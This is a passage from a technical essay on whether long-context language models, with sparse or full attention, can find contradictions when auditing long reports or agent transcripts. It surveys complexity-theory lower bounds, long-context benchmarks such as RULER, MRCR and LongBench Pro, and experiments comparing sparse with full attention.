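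*Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020) uses the orthogonal vectors conjecture to show that sparse attention can need many more layers than full attention. The task is to find, for each of n vectors of length 1, the vector furthest from it. One layer of full attention can do this by using each vector as a key and its negative as a query, so that the best match is the vector pointing most nearly the opposite way. A model that compares only about n pairs of tokens per layer needs almost n layers.

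In the proof, each sparse layer takes about n steps, so a model with n^{0.9} layers would finish in about n^{1.9} steps. One could quickly tell from its output whether any two vectors were orthogonal, which would refute the conjecture. A real model has a fixed number of layers, so it must fail on some sufficiently long input. Zaheer and colleagues also prove that sparse attention with a global token and enough layers can approximate any continuous function on sequences of a given length. A sparse model with enough layers could therefore do the task, and the lower bound concerns how much computation that takes.

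Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, extend the limit to any method, including ordinary software. They represent each document by a list showing which key words it contains, and measure similarity by the cosine, which is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. Two documents with 4 and 9 key words, 3 of them shared, have a similarity of 3/6, or 0.5. Assuming the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no method can always find the least similar pair among n documents in substantially fewer than n² steps. Accepting a pair within a fixed factor of the minimum doesn't help, because the minimum is zero when two documents share no key words, and any multiple of zero is zero.

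They prove a similar bound for finding the most similar pair, assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and longer lists of key words. This task looks closer to auditing, since contradictory sentences often share most of their words. They also show that a single attention head, with suitable processing before and after it, can detect an orthogonal pair. In their construction, some output is at least 1/(n+1) if such a pair exists, and every output is below 1/n^{1.5} if none does. For n = 2,000 documents, these values are about 0.0005 and 0.00001, so the calculation must be precise enough to tell them apart.

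### Limits that need no conjecture

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, study a simpler kind of pair. In their Match2 task, a model is given a list of whole numbers and must decide, for each number, whether it and another in the list add up to a multiple of M. If M is 100, 37 matches 63. One full-attention head can solve this for the whole list, even when each query and key has only three numbers.

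Match3 is the task of finding three numbers in a list that add up to a multiple of M. A single layer of full attention fails at it unless the layer's size grows almost in proportion to the length of the list. In the proof, two people each hold part of the input and must exchange a minimum number of bits to find the answer, which is more than a small layer can carry. Sanford and colleagues only conjecture that models with several layers face a similar limit. Alman and Yu point out that a textbook algorithm solves Match3 in about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so the difficulty isn't just computing time.

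Contradictions can also involve three claims, any two of which are compatible. For example, a report may state that engineers tested bridges 7 and 8 on the same day, that they tested bridge 8 on 4 May and that they tested bridge 7 on 6 May. A report with 2,000 claims has about 1.3 billion such triples to check. Sanford and colleagues think that problems that can only be solved by considering three items together are rare in practice, because text usually contains hints. They show that two layers are enough if two of the three numbers are neighbours, and one layer if all three lie within a short fixed distance. The bridge contradiction is harder to find if the claims are in three separate chapters, but a reader who writes down "bridge 7 was therefore tested on 4 May" then has only two claims to compare.

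Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention*, return to pairs and prove a limit for a single layer of sparse attention that selects compressed blocks. To solve essentially the Match2 task, the layer must satisfy

$$H d p = \Omega(B \log n)$$

H is the number of heads, d the length of each key, p the number of bits per number, and B the block size. Intuitively, the summary of a block must preserve every number in it, which takes about B log n bits. The bound is unconditional but easy to meet. For blocks of 64 tokens in the bridge report, B log n is about 1,100, while a layer with 128 heads, keys of 128 numbers and 16 bits per number has an Hdp of 262,144. The theorem omits a constant factor, but it would have to be very large for the bound to matter here.

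Their theorem about mixing full and linear attention is even further from practice. It concerns chained lookups, in which each answer determines where to look next, as when an auditor goes from a bridge to its crane and from the crane to its certificate. In the smallest case, three full-attention layers can solve the task, but one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers can't if Hdp is at most n^{1/1024}. For the layer just described, that condition holds only if n is at least 2^{18,432}, a number with more than 5,500 digits. No document will be that long, so the theorem doesn't show that a current hybrid model would fail at the auditor's lookup.

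### From the theorems to an audit

If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, no reader whose computation grows roughly in proportion to a text's length can find every contradiction in every possible text, so a company can't promise that such a reader will. But the conditional bounds are also consistent with a reader that fails on only one artificial text in a million, so they can't be used to estimate recall on ordinary reports.

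The time-based bounds also don't cover most of the models in the previous section's table, because they apply only to designs that remain close to linear throughout, such as purely windowed models. Kimi K3 and several others keep some full-attention layers, and DSA's indexer still scores every pair. In DeepSeek-V4's heavily compressed layers, computation grows with the square of the length. The same is true of any design that attends to a fixed fraction of pairs, since a twentieth of all pairs still quadruples when the text doubles.

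A model that computes all the pairs can still miss a contradiction. The proofs in favour of full attention assume that each item is already a single vector, and they use weights that mathematicians chose for the task. In a real report, a claim may take up 20 tokens, and the model has to condense them into a form it can compare before attention can match the claim with another. It also has to have learned to do this in training.

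Writing out its reasoning or going through the text several times helps a reader a great deal with chained lookups. Ye and colleagues cite a proof that one small layer can solve their chained task if it writes down the intermediate steps, while a small model with as many layers as the task has steps can't solve it without writing. For pair search in the worst case, extra writing helps only if the reader uses it to make the missing comparisons. A reader that wrote ten tokens about every pair among 2,000 claims would write about 20 million tokens.

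Most real contradictions probably don't require this much work, because claims about named things can first be grouped by subject. Suppose the 2,000 claims concern 200 subjects, with ten claims about each. Comparing claims only within each group leaves 9,000 pairs. At 100 tokens per pair, a model could judge them all in 900,000 tokens, compared with about 200 million for every pair in the report. Ordinary software can also solve Match2 without comparing all pairs, because a program that reads 37 can look up the matching number, 63, in a table. The truck weights can be matched in the same way, provided that the reader recognises "the test vehicle" in chapter 11 as the same truck.

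Sorting is much less useful when a contradiction depends on inference. One chapter might state that the survey team never worked after dark, while another describes a photograph the team took by the light of its headlamps. The two passages may share no key words, and a reader would be unlikely to know in advance to file the photograph under working hours. General claims are also a problem, because a statement about every bridge belongs in every group. If 50 of the 2,000 claims were that general, comparing them with everything else would add almost 100,000 pairs.

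Checking an agent's transcript against its instructions is usually easier than searching a report for unknown contradictions. Checking 20 rules against 5,000 actions means checking 100,000 pairs, and doubling the number of actions only doubles the work. The rules are also known in advance, so a reader can keep them in view while reading each part of the transcript. The lower bounds for pair search don't apply to this task as long as the list of rules stays short. A rule may still be hard to apply, though, if a violation shows only across several actions.

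## Standard tests of long inputs and what they show

The proofs are about the hardest possible texts, but most audits involve ordinary ones. Researchers usually measure how well models read long inputs by building a text around a question whose answer they know, then varying the text's length and recording how the model's score changes.

### How the tests work

The best-known test is needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence, the needle, into a long series of essays and asks the model about it. Repeating this with many input lengths and needle positions shows where the model begins to fail. Most recent models score close to 100%. The task is easy because the question usually repeats words from the needle and nothing else in the essays resembles the needle.

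*NoLiMa* (Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the words that the question shares with the text. In one item, the text includes the sentence "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the model has to say which character has been to Helsinki. It can answer only if it connects the museum with the city. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 99.3% on short inputs and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports that 72.4% of the items need outside knowledge of this kind. GPT-4o evidently had that knowledge, given its score on short inputs, so the drop came from the added text. An auditor of the bridge report has to make the same kind of connection to recognise "the test vehicle" as the load-test truck.

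*RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) adds tasks with several pieces of information. In its retrieval tasks, the text contains many needles, or the model has to find several at once. In variable tracking, the text might include X1 = 12345, then X2 = X1 several thousand tokens later, and X3 = X2 later still. When asked which variables equal 12345, the model should list all three. In aggregation tasks, the model must take in a whole long list to find its most common words. Aggregation is the RULER task most like finding the rounding fault in the bridge report. Hsieh and colleagues found that only about half of the models with a claimed window of 32,000 tokens or more performed satisfactorily at 32,000. Researchers also use RULER to compare sparse with full attention.

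OpenAI's MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, tests whether a model can tell near-identical passages apart and keep track of their order. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user might request a poem about otters eight times, among many requests for other writing. The model must then copy out, say, the third otter poem. The score is the similarity between its copy and the original.

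GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, fills the input with a list of one-way links between nodes with meaningless names. Suppose the links are a→b, a→c, b→d, c→d and c→e. Starting from a, the nodes exactly two steps away are d and e. In the real test, the list is many thousands of tokens long, and the next link to follow could be anywhere in it. Chroma points out that a longer input also means a larger graph, so a falling score may reflect a harder problem as well as a longer text.

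*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether a model can list the lines removed from a text, such as a poem, when given both the original and the shortened copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on inputs that averaged only about 5,000 tokens. One explanation is that attention works by matching queries to keys, and a missing line has no key in the copy. Models did better when the testers put placeholders where the lines had been. An auditor looking for the missing chapter on bridge 7 has only the introduction's list to check against, not a complete version.

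### What length does by itself

In July 2025 Chroma, which makes search software for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. The company has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, though it published its code. Its main experiments kept the question and needle fixed and changed only the amount of surrounding text, with eight lengths and eleven needle positions for each combination. The surrounding text came from essays by the investor Paul Graham or from research papers, and the researchers checked that it didn't already contain an answer.

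They wrote eight needles for each question and used five programs that turn text into lists of numbers to measure how close each needle was to the question in meaning. For the essays, similarity ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 is the closest match. The stronger models did well on even the least similar pairs when inputs were short, but as inputs grew, their scores fell faster on those pairs than on more similar ones.

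Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences that resemble the needle but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. In the needle, that advice was to write every week. One distractor contained a professor's advice to write every day, and another contained a classmate's advice that the author no longer believed. A single distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop was larger on longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The bridge report has many distractors because its twelve chapters all describe similar tests, cracks and measurements.

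More surprisingly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. The study doesn't establish why, but the result suggests that tests with disconnected filler may overstate how well a model reads a coherent report.

In a more realistic experiment, Chroma tested models on 306 questions about chat histories, using both the full histories, which averaged 113,000 tokens, and extracts of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better with the extracts. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that two dates were missing from the history. A model that made this mistake in an audit would report an omission that didn't exist.

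In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du and colleagues (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding, and checked separately whether each could retrieve the relevant text exactly. Even when retrieval was perfect, performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, at lengths well within the models' claimed context windows. It still fell when the input was padded only with blank space, and when the researchers blocked attention to the padding, so distraction can't fully explain the drop. Scores improved somewhat when the model first recited the relevant text and then solved the problem from that recitation.

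So a model might pass a retrieval test by quoting both truck weights and still fail to conclude that they conflict.

### Whether the middle is still the worst place

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that document came first, 54% when it was in the middle and 63% when it came last. Without any documents, it scored 56%. The result became well known, and many people still arrange their prompts to keep important text out of the middle.

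The position effect no longer appears in simple retrieval. In 2025, Chroma found no notable difference between the eleven needle positions it tested. Position did matter in another Chroma experiment, where models had to copy a long run of one repeated word containing a single different word. They were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning, especially in longer texts. Depending on the task, models may therefore still be somewhat more likely to catch an early fault than a late one. Position effects in agent monitoring need to be tested separately.

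### The newest scores

OpenAI published near-perfect MRCR scores for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini figures in the table come from Anthropic and date from the first half of 2026. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M-Token Context* repeats most of them, and allthings.how gives those for Opus 4.7 and for Opus 4.6 at the shorter length. All use the version of the test with eight near-identical requests. K stands for a thousand tokens.

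| Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% (256K) | 78.3% (1M) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 65.1% (1M) |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (1M) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% (256K) | 32.2% (1M) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 25.9% (1M) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% (1M) |

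A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would score at least 12.5%. At a million tokens, Sonnet 4.5 scored not far above that. Comparisons between companies are rough, because each ran its own tests and OpenAI's length bands include shorter inputs than Anthropic's. OpenAI also reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, but a company that audits thousands of transcripts may choose a cheaper setting. Developers can generate unlimited practice items of this kind, so some of the improvement may be specific to the format.

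Newer models aren't always better at reading long inputs. Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering, but its MRCR score at a million tokens was less than half as high. A company that upgraded its auditing model because of the coding results could have ended up with a worse reader of long transcripts without noticing.

GraphWalks scores are lower. For graphs of more than 128,000 tokens, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from the first half of 2026, at 80.0%, Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. Research & Development World lists Opus 4.7 at 41.2%, but warns that the companies grouped their inputs by length differently, so the gap between Mythos and the others is uncertain. These figures are also older than Astra's. Even the September scores may understate what the best models can do, because both OpenAI (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra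 and Sol*) and Anthropic (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*) updated their leading models in November 2026.

Astra's result shows that a model can reliably distinguish similar passages across hundreds of thousands of tokens, contrary to the older view. Its score of 100% up to 512,000 tokens also rules out weaker performance in the middle of the input on this task. With a score of 96.3%, the model could still do badly at some positions. If the whole loss fell on a tenth of them, it would score only 63% there.

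The *NoLiMa* and *AbsenceBench* scores above, and those of Du and colleagues, come from models that are now several generations old, so the exact scores are probably a poor guide to Astra's performance. The distinctions between matching words and matching meanings, and between finding text and reasoning from it, still matter because MRCR doesn't test whether a model can draw inferences from the passages or detect omissions.

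### A test that includes contradictions

*LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) comes closer to an auditor's work. It has 1,500 questions about real documents in English and Chinese, at six lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Language models drafted the questions and answers, and human experts checked them. The answers were fully correct in 97.3% of a sample of 300. In one of the 25 kinds of task, the model must find contradictory passages anywhere in a document without being told what they are about.

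The measure for this task is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a document has four contradictory passages and the model lists five passages, three of which are correct, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67. Listing every passage would give a very low F1.

The best of the 46 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 73.42 out of 100 overall, ahead of GPT-5 at 72.61. Length made little difference to Gemini, which scored 74.50 at 8,000 tokens and 71.77 at 256,000. The type of task mattered more. Scores were 7 to 11 points lower on questions that required evidence from across the document than on those about a particular part of it. Scores averaged below 49 on tasks involving consistency and long-range tracking, compared with more than 80 on retrieval and on putting events in order.

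The gap between 49 and 80 probably exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because the scoring differs. A random ordering of events gets about half of the pairs right, while naming random passages as contradictory scores close to zero. The low average also covers spelling errors, rule violations and questions about dialogue, not just contradictions. The test has only 60 contradiction questions, ten at each length, which is too few to show precisely how distance affects scores.

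Chen and colleagues also cut the middle out of documents that were too long for a model, so some models didn't receive the full text. A model with a window of 128,000 tokens, 8,000 of them reserved for the answer, would have received only about 47% of a 256,000-token document. Its score at that length partly reflects the truncation.

Reasoning before answering helped many models, which fits the idea that auditors benefit from making notes. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score rose from 56.07 to 69.87, but its score on the hardest questions rose by only about four points. The models in this test are more than a year old, so current ones may well do better, but MRCR scores alone can't show by how much.

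### Why a perfect needle score is not enough

Suppose an auditor asks a model what the load-test truck in the bridge report weighed according to the introduction and according to chapter 11, then whether the report is consistent about the truck's weight, and finally whether the report contains any contradictions. All three questions concern the same two sentences, but only the first is a needle question. To answer the second, the model has to find the sentences without being told where they are, and compare them. To answer the third, it also has to realise that the truck's weight is worth checking, among 2,000 other claims.

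In a needle test, the question includes the search term. When a model is asked more generally to find contradictions, it must either notice them as it reads or come up with its own list of things to check. A perfect needle score shows that the model could look up a fact once it had thought to do so. That makes checking one claim at a time more promising, but it doesn't show that the model would think to look for the fact without being told.

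Models can report anomalies without being asked to look for them. In Chroma's copying experiment, Claude Opus 4 was told only to reproduce the text, but it sometimes pointed out that one "apples" had appeared among thousands of repetitions of "apple". That anomaly was very conspicuous because every other word was the same. An error like "20 tonnes" on page 180 is less conspicuous, because it looks normal unless it is compared with page 3.

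Standard needle tests also reveal little about false positives, because every item contains a needle. A model that always produced an answer would lose no points for doing so. An auditor needs to know how the model behaves when there's nothing to find. A model with a perfect needle score could still wrongly see a conflict in 1% of the claims it checks, which would mean 20 false alarms in a clean report of 2,000 claims.

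A needle test also differs from an audit in that it has a known number of answers, so the model can stop once it has found them. A report might contain no contradictions or fifteen, and the model has to decide when it has looked hard enough. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) finds that as the context grew in long web searches, four leading open models increasingly gave up or settled too early on uncertain answers. A user can see that a search has failed if the model gives up without an answer, but a model that gives up halfway through an audit may report that it found no contradictions, which is also the correct report for a text without any.

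## Experiments comparing sparse with full attention

Researchers measure how much accuracy a model loses with sparse attention by running it on the same questions twice, once with full attention and once with some token pairs left out. Nawrot and colleagues did this for 7,065 combinations of model, method, budget, task and length.

The experiments used nine models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Of the six sparse methods, Vertical-Slash, FlexPrefill and Block-Sparse skip token pairs in prefill. SnapKV, Quest and Ada-SnapKV skip them in decoding; Ada-SnapKV is a version of SnapKV that gives some attention heads more of the budget. None requires retraining. The inputs had 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The experiments also tested Qwen and Llama on 128,000-token inputs with Vertical-Slash and Quest. Gemma officially supports 128,000 tokens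 but scored close to zero at that length.

### Scope and dispersion

The nine tasks differ in scope (how much information the model must take in) and dispersion (how hard that information is to locate). The smallest budget a model can work with depends heavily on both.

| Task | Scope | Dispersion | Budget at which scores fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer one question about a numbered document among many others | Low | Low | Little loss even at 1/20 |
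| Extract four values from a long list, or answer 16 questions about named chapters of a story | Low | Low | 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Find the ten most frequent words, or the three chapters in which nobody buys anything | High | Low | 1/2 to 1/3 with some methods |
| Follow a chain of variables, or name the item that a character acquired just before another | Low | High | 1/2 to 1/3 with some methods |

The single-question tasks need little of the budget because the question gives the document's number and the answer is in one place. With 16 questions, the same budget has to cover 16 places. At 64,000 tokens and a budget of 1/20, SnapKV keeps about 3,300 tokens per head, or roughly 200 per question if divided equally.

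The harder tasks also give the model more help than an auditor would get. In the chapter-filtering task, the prompt states that exactly three chapters contain no purchase. In the item task, the character acquires something in every chapter, so the model only has to find the right chapter and look at the one before it. Both tasks were still difficult for the largest models.

A company that tested sparse attention only on single questions would conclude that a budget of 1/20 is safe. An average over all nine tasks would also be misleading, because three of them are easy single-question tasks.

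### Savings in reading and in writing

Vertical-Slash did well when the model had to look up specific facts, while Block-Sparse was better for following chains and filtering chapters. This fits their designs, since Vertical-Slash makes one fine-grained selection for the whole text and Block-Sparse makes coarser selections for each part.

Nawrot and colleagues also varied how many of the input's last queries Vertical-Slash uses to make its selection. The best number was 512 for the retrieval tasks and 256 for the others, which roughly tracked the length of the questions.

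FlexPrefill, which adjusts its budget to the text, did no better than Vertical-Slash and sometimes did worse. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that its threshold captures the tokens with the most attention and misses information spread thinly over the rest.

Quest worked with smaller budgets than any of the prefill methods and generalised better across tasks. SnapKV and Ada-SnapKV did worse than Quest overall because they can't recover a deleted token that becomes relevant later. Quest did worse than Ada-SnapKV at extracting values from lists of random strings, perhaps because it doesn't distinguish well between blocks of random symbols, but did better on natural stories.

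Sparse attention is safer in decoding than in prefill, but most of an audit's computation is in prefill. It also saves less prefill computation than the budget suggests, because the rest of the model still has to run. In the Qwen models, attention takes about 40% of prefill computation at 16,000 tokens and 68% at 64,000. A budget of 1/5 therefore cuts prefill computation by a factor of only 1.5 at 16,000 tokens and 2.2 at 64,000. Decoding takes a larger share of the computation if the reader writes long reasoning before its verdict.

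There is still a good argument for sparse attention when computation is limited. At 128,000 tokens, larger Qwen models with sparse attention scored higher on average than smaller ones with full attention that used the same amount of computation. The best prefill budgets were between 1/5 and 1/15. But these scores are again averages over the nine tasks, so a larger sparse model could do better overall and still be worse for an audit.

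### Why a smaller share can be enough in a longer text

Nawrot and colleagues measure the loss from sparse attention as a relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{sparse}}}{p_{\text{full}}}$$

Here p is the mean score with each kind of attention. If a model scores 60 with full attention and 48 with sparse attention, the relative error is 0.2. At a budget of 1/20, the relative error averaged over all tasks, methods and models was about 0.33 at 16,000 tokens, 0.26 at 32,000 and 0.20 at 64,000.

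Much of the improvement arises because the same share of a longer text contains more tokens. A twentieth of a 16,000-token text is about 820 tokens, and a twentieth of a 64,000-token text is about 3,280. To keep the error near 0.2, a model needed about 1/10 of the text at 16,000 tokens (roughly 1,640 tokens), 1/15 at 32,000 (2,190) and 1/20 at 64,000 (3,280). The number of tokens needed therefore doubled when the text became four times as long. If the count had stayed at 1,640, the error would have risen to about 0.26 at 32,000 tokens, and the budget at 64,000 would have been 1/40 of the text.

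This may be because later chapters repeat names and facts from earlier ones, so the model can skip more of the later text. That is less reassuring for an auditor, because repetition elsewhere in the bridge report doesn't help a model that has skipped one of the two truck weights.

These results suggest that methods that select a fixed number of tokens, such as the 2,048 in DeepSeek Sparse Attention, may lose accuracy as texts grow. If the pattern continued, a million-token text would require selecting about 13,000 tokens to keep the error at 0.2. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the three lengths tested, and a model trained with sparse attention may need fewer tokens. Kubicek and colleagues found that, in their own trained method, selecting 4,096 distant tokens preserved accuracy beyond a million tokens better than selecting fewer did.

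### Trained selection up to ten million tokens

Kubicek and colleagues compared sparse and full attention at much greater lengths, using Qwen3.8-27B. They replaced the model's full-attention layers with their method of grouping keys by content, and trained only the part that selects tokens.

The main sparse version stayed within five points of the full-attention original up to a million tokens. At ten million it scored higher, with 63.9 against 59.9 on RULER and 29.1 against 19.8 on PaperTrail, a test the researchers built from scientific papers. Ten million tokens is far beyond the model's advertised window, and the researchers had to stretch its position encoding by a factor of 40 to get there. Full attention may have scored lower simply because the model wasn't trained for these conditions, so the results don't show that sparse attention reads better in general. The RULER scores at this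 length also come from only 20 prompts per task.

PaperTrail is the closest of these tests to contradiction-finding. The researchers wrote pairs of fake papers and hid them among real ones. In one pair, the first paper introduces a method whose memory budget grows as the 0.43 power of the text's length, and the second renames the method and revises the exponent to 0.61. They also added sentences to real papers, and some of these sentences still give the old exponent after the revision. The easiest questions require one paper to answer, harder ones require two, and the hardest require three or more.

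At ten million tokens, the sparse version of Qwen scored 53.3 on the one-paper questions and 32.2 on the two-paper ones, compared with 32.2 and 22.2 for full attention. Its overall lead came entirely from these easier questions. Both versions did very poorly on the hardest questions, where the overall averages imply scores of about 2 for the sparse version and about 5 for full attention.

Kubicek and colleagues also asked questions that the papers didn't answer. At 512,000 tokens, the original Qwen recognised that all of them were unanswerable, while a version that selects blocks of four consecutive tokens did so 94.4% of the time. They asked each of the 18 questions three times, so the difference is three wrong replies out of 54. If the difference held up in larger tests, the block-selecting version would raise more false alarms in an audit.

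Small samples make it easy to claim that sparse attention is as good as full attention. The researchers used 60 questions from LongBench v2, a test of long-document understanding, which gave a margin of error of 11.6 points. One sparse version scored 8.3 points below full attention, but because this was within the margin of error, the difference was not counted as significant.

They also trained small models of about 0.5 billion parameters from scratch with different kinds of attention. Each sparse model attended to about 2,560 tokens per query, or 2% of a 128,000-token input.

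| Attention | RULER at 4,000 tokens | RULER at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 53.9 | 34.7 |
| Grouping by content (their method) | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| DeepSeek's Native Sparse Attention | 39.4 | 19.2 |
| Sliding window | 26.7 | 3.0 |

Researchers outside DeepSeek ran this test of its Native Sparse Attention, but they have a rival method and used a far smaller model than DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 also don't use this design. Native Sparse Attention was already 14.5 points behind at 4,000 tokens, where it could attend to more than half of the text, so some of the gap probably has little to do with distance.

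All the models did about equally well on short common-sense questions. Their losses, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, were also similar, at 1.085 for full attention and 1.154 for the sliding window. A developer who looked only at these measures could miss that the sliding-window model had lost nearly all its ability to use distant text.

### Other results close to full attention

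*DisSparse* (Nazaraliyev, Sadredini and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested a system that keeps selecting blocks of the cache until they cover a set share of the attention weight. On Llama 3.1 8B, the system's average score on RULER was within 0.8 points of full attention's at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. On twelve tasks from LongBench, another collection of questions about long texts, it scored 52.20, compared with 52.01 for full attention, while using an average of 610 tokens per head.

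The system uses sparse attention only in decoding, after the model has read the whole input with full attention. It also keeps full attention in the first two layers. The results are good evidence that a model can write its verdict from a small part of the cache, but they don't show that it could have read the report with sparse attention.

The experiments also show how much the allocation of a token budget matters. Quest with a fixed 128 tokens solved 40% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 78% for full attention. *DisSparse* also reached 78% with an average of 97 tokens, and could use more whenever a head's attention was spread out. It also selected individual tokens in this test rather than whole blocks, which may explain part of the gain.

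Xie, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity*, kept every token but compared only the largest few numbers in each query and key. This avoids the problem of skipping the page with the truck's weight. At 32,000 tokens, a small model using this method found 82% or 83% of needles, depending on the setting, against 80% with full attention. However, they had trained the model on the needle task itself, with a single target among repeated "#" characters, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would perform on real reports.

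### Where sparse attention loses a lot

In *Long-Context Modeling with Dynamic Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Memory-Constrained LLM Inference*, Xiong, Zou and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses with some of the same model families. They gave each sparse method a budget of 1/8 and ran RULER at 48,000 tokens on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. Full attention scored 75.2, their method 71.5, Quest 68.2 and a block-sparse method 43.1. In needle tests, the performance of block-sparse attention dropped sharply when the needle lay outside the blocks it had selected.

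How much StreamingLLM lowers scores depends on the task. With the same budget on LongBench, its score for summarising fell only from 29.4 to 27.7, but its score on a group of artificial tasks fell from 44.0 to 26.0. A summary can remain good when the model has skipped much of the middle of a text, so a good summary is weak evidence that a reader has taken in all of it.

The poor block-sparse result seems to conflict with Nawrot and colleagues' finding that block selection is the better choice for tasks with high scope or dispersion. Block size may explain some of the difference. Nawrot and colleagues chose blocks of 16 tokens after finding that smaller blocks worked better, and Kubicek and colleagues found that accuracy fell earlier with blocks of 64 tokens than with blocks of 8. The position of the block boundaries also matters. Xiong and colleagues cut the text where its content shifts.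 When they switched to fixed boundaries, their method's average LongBench score fell from 31.8 to 28.0, which is about what ordinary block-sparse attention scored.

The steepest loss comes from a very small model with a very small attention budget. Ruiz Williams (2026), in *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding*, tested Qwen2-0.5B on 45 retrieval prompts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. With sparse attention, each head could use 97 positions: the first token, the latest 64 and two distant blocks of 16. The model retrieved the fact in 27 of the 45 cases with full attention and in 8 with sparse attention. When it reused each selection for 16 steps, it succeeded in only 3.

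On a separate set of 30 prompts, full attention succeeded 17 times and the same sparse method 9 times. A simulation of H2O, which keeps the tokens that have received the most attention so far, never succeeded. This supports the earlier concern about deleting a truck weight that isn't mentioned again for 177 pages.

Ruiz Williams also explains why keeping most of the attention weight isn't enough. If a method omits tokens with a combined weight of ε, the head's output changes by

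$$o^{\text{sparse}} - o^{\text{full}} = \varepsilon\,(o_C - o_D)$$

where o_C is the weighted average of the values it keeps and o_D that of the values it omits. Suppose that a head on page 180 gives "30-tonne" 2% of its attention and a sparse method drops only that token. The output changes by just 2% of the difference between the two averages, which is harmless for most purposes. But if no other head or layer links the two figures, the model has lost all its evidence of the conflict.

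In one of the paper's measurements, the sparse method kept 92.30% of the attention weight in a middle layer, nearly matching the 92.52% from the best possible choice of blocks. The retrieval failures came from a separate test of the same model with the same 97 positions. Developers who report only how much attention weight their method keeps therefore omit important information about retrieval failures.

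### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers tested. Sparse attention comes closest to full attention mostly when the selection is trained, when prefill uses full attention, or when the questions are about one or two facts. Large losses appear when untrained methods read the input sparsely, when the answer depends on many places in the text, or when the budget is tiny. The smallest budget tested was 97 positions, about 1% of an 8,000-token text.

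Training helps, but it doesn't guarantee a good selection of tokens. Native Sparse Attention and the grouping method were both trained from the start with the same data and about the same number of tokens per query, yet their RULER scores at 128,000 tokens differed by 13 points.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Ruiz Williams and the training experiment by Kubicek and colleagues both used models of about 0.5 billion parameters, and neither repeated the test with a larger one. The smaller model in the retrieval test was already weak, failing 18 of 45 prompts with full attention. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro may not lose as much from sparse attention.

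### Where contradiction-finding probably falls

None of these experiments compares models that audit the same report or transcript and differ only in their type of attention, so we have to infer the effect of sparse attention on an auditor's recall from other tasks.

Checking whether the introduction and chapter 11 agree on the truck's weight is low in scope and fairly low in dispersion, because the question specifies both the subject and where to look. Trained sparse attention should handle it well. Noticing that the chapter on bridge 7 is missing is high in scope, much like finding the chapters without a purchase. Checking a whole transcript for one forbidden action is also high in scope, though the rule at least specifies what to look for.

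In an open search for contradictions, the model has to take in every claim, and the relevance of one claim depends on another that could be anywhere. None of the nine tasks Nawrot and colleagues tested is high on both of these demands, and tasks high on only one could already suffer at an attention budget of 1/2 or 1/3. I expect open contradiction-finding to be at least as fragile under untrained prefill methods.

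Trained models may have less trouble with dispersion than these results suggest. In tests by Kubicek and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 100 on RULER's variable-tracking task at ten million tokens using its own sparse attention. Scope looks like the harder problem. On the task of finding the most common words, every method they tested scored 5 or less at that length, including full attention in Qwen3.8-27B. Switching an auditing model back to full attention might recover some missed links between distant passages, but the model would still struggle to take in everything at once.

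## Tests with errors planted or found in long documents

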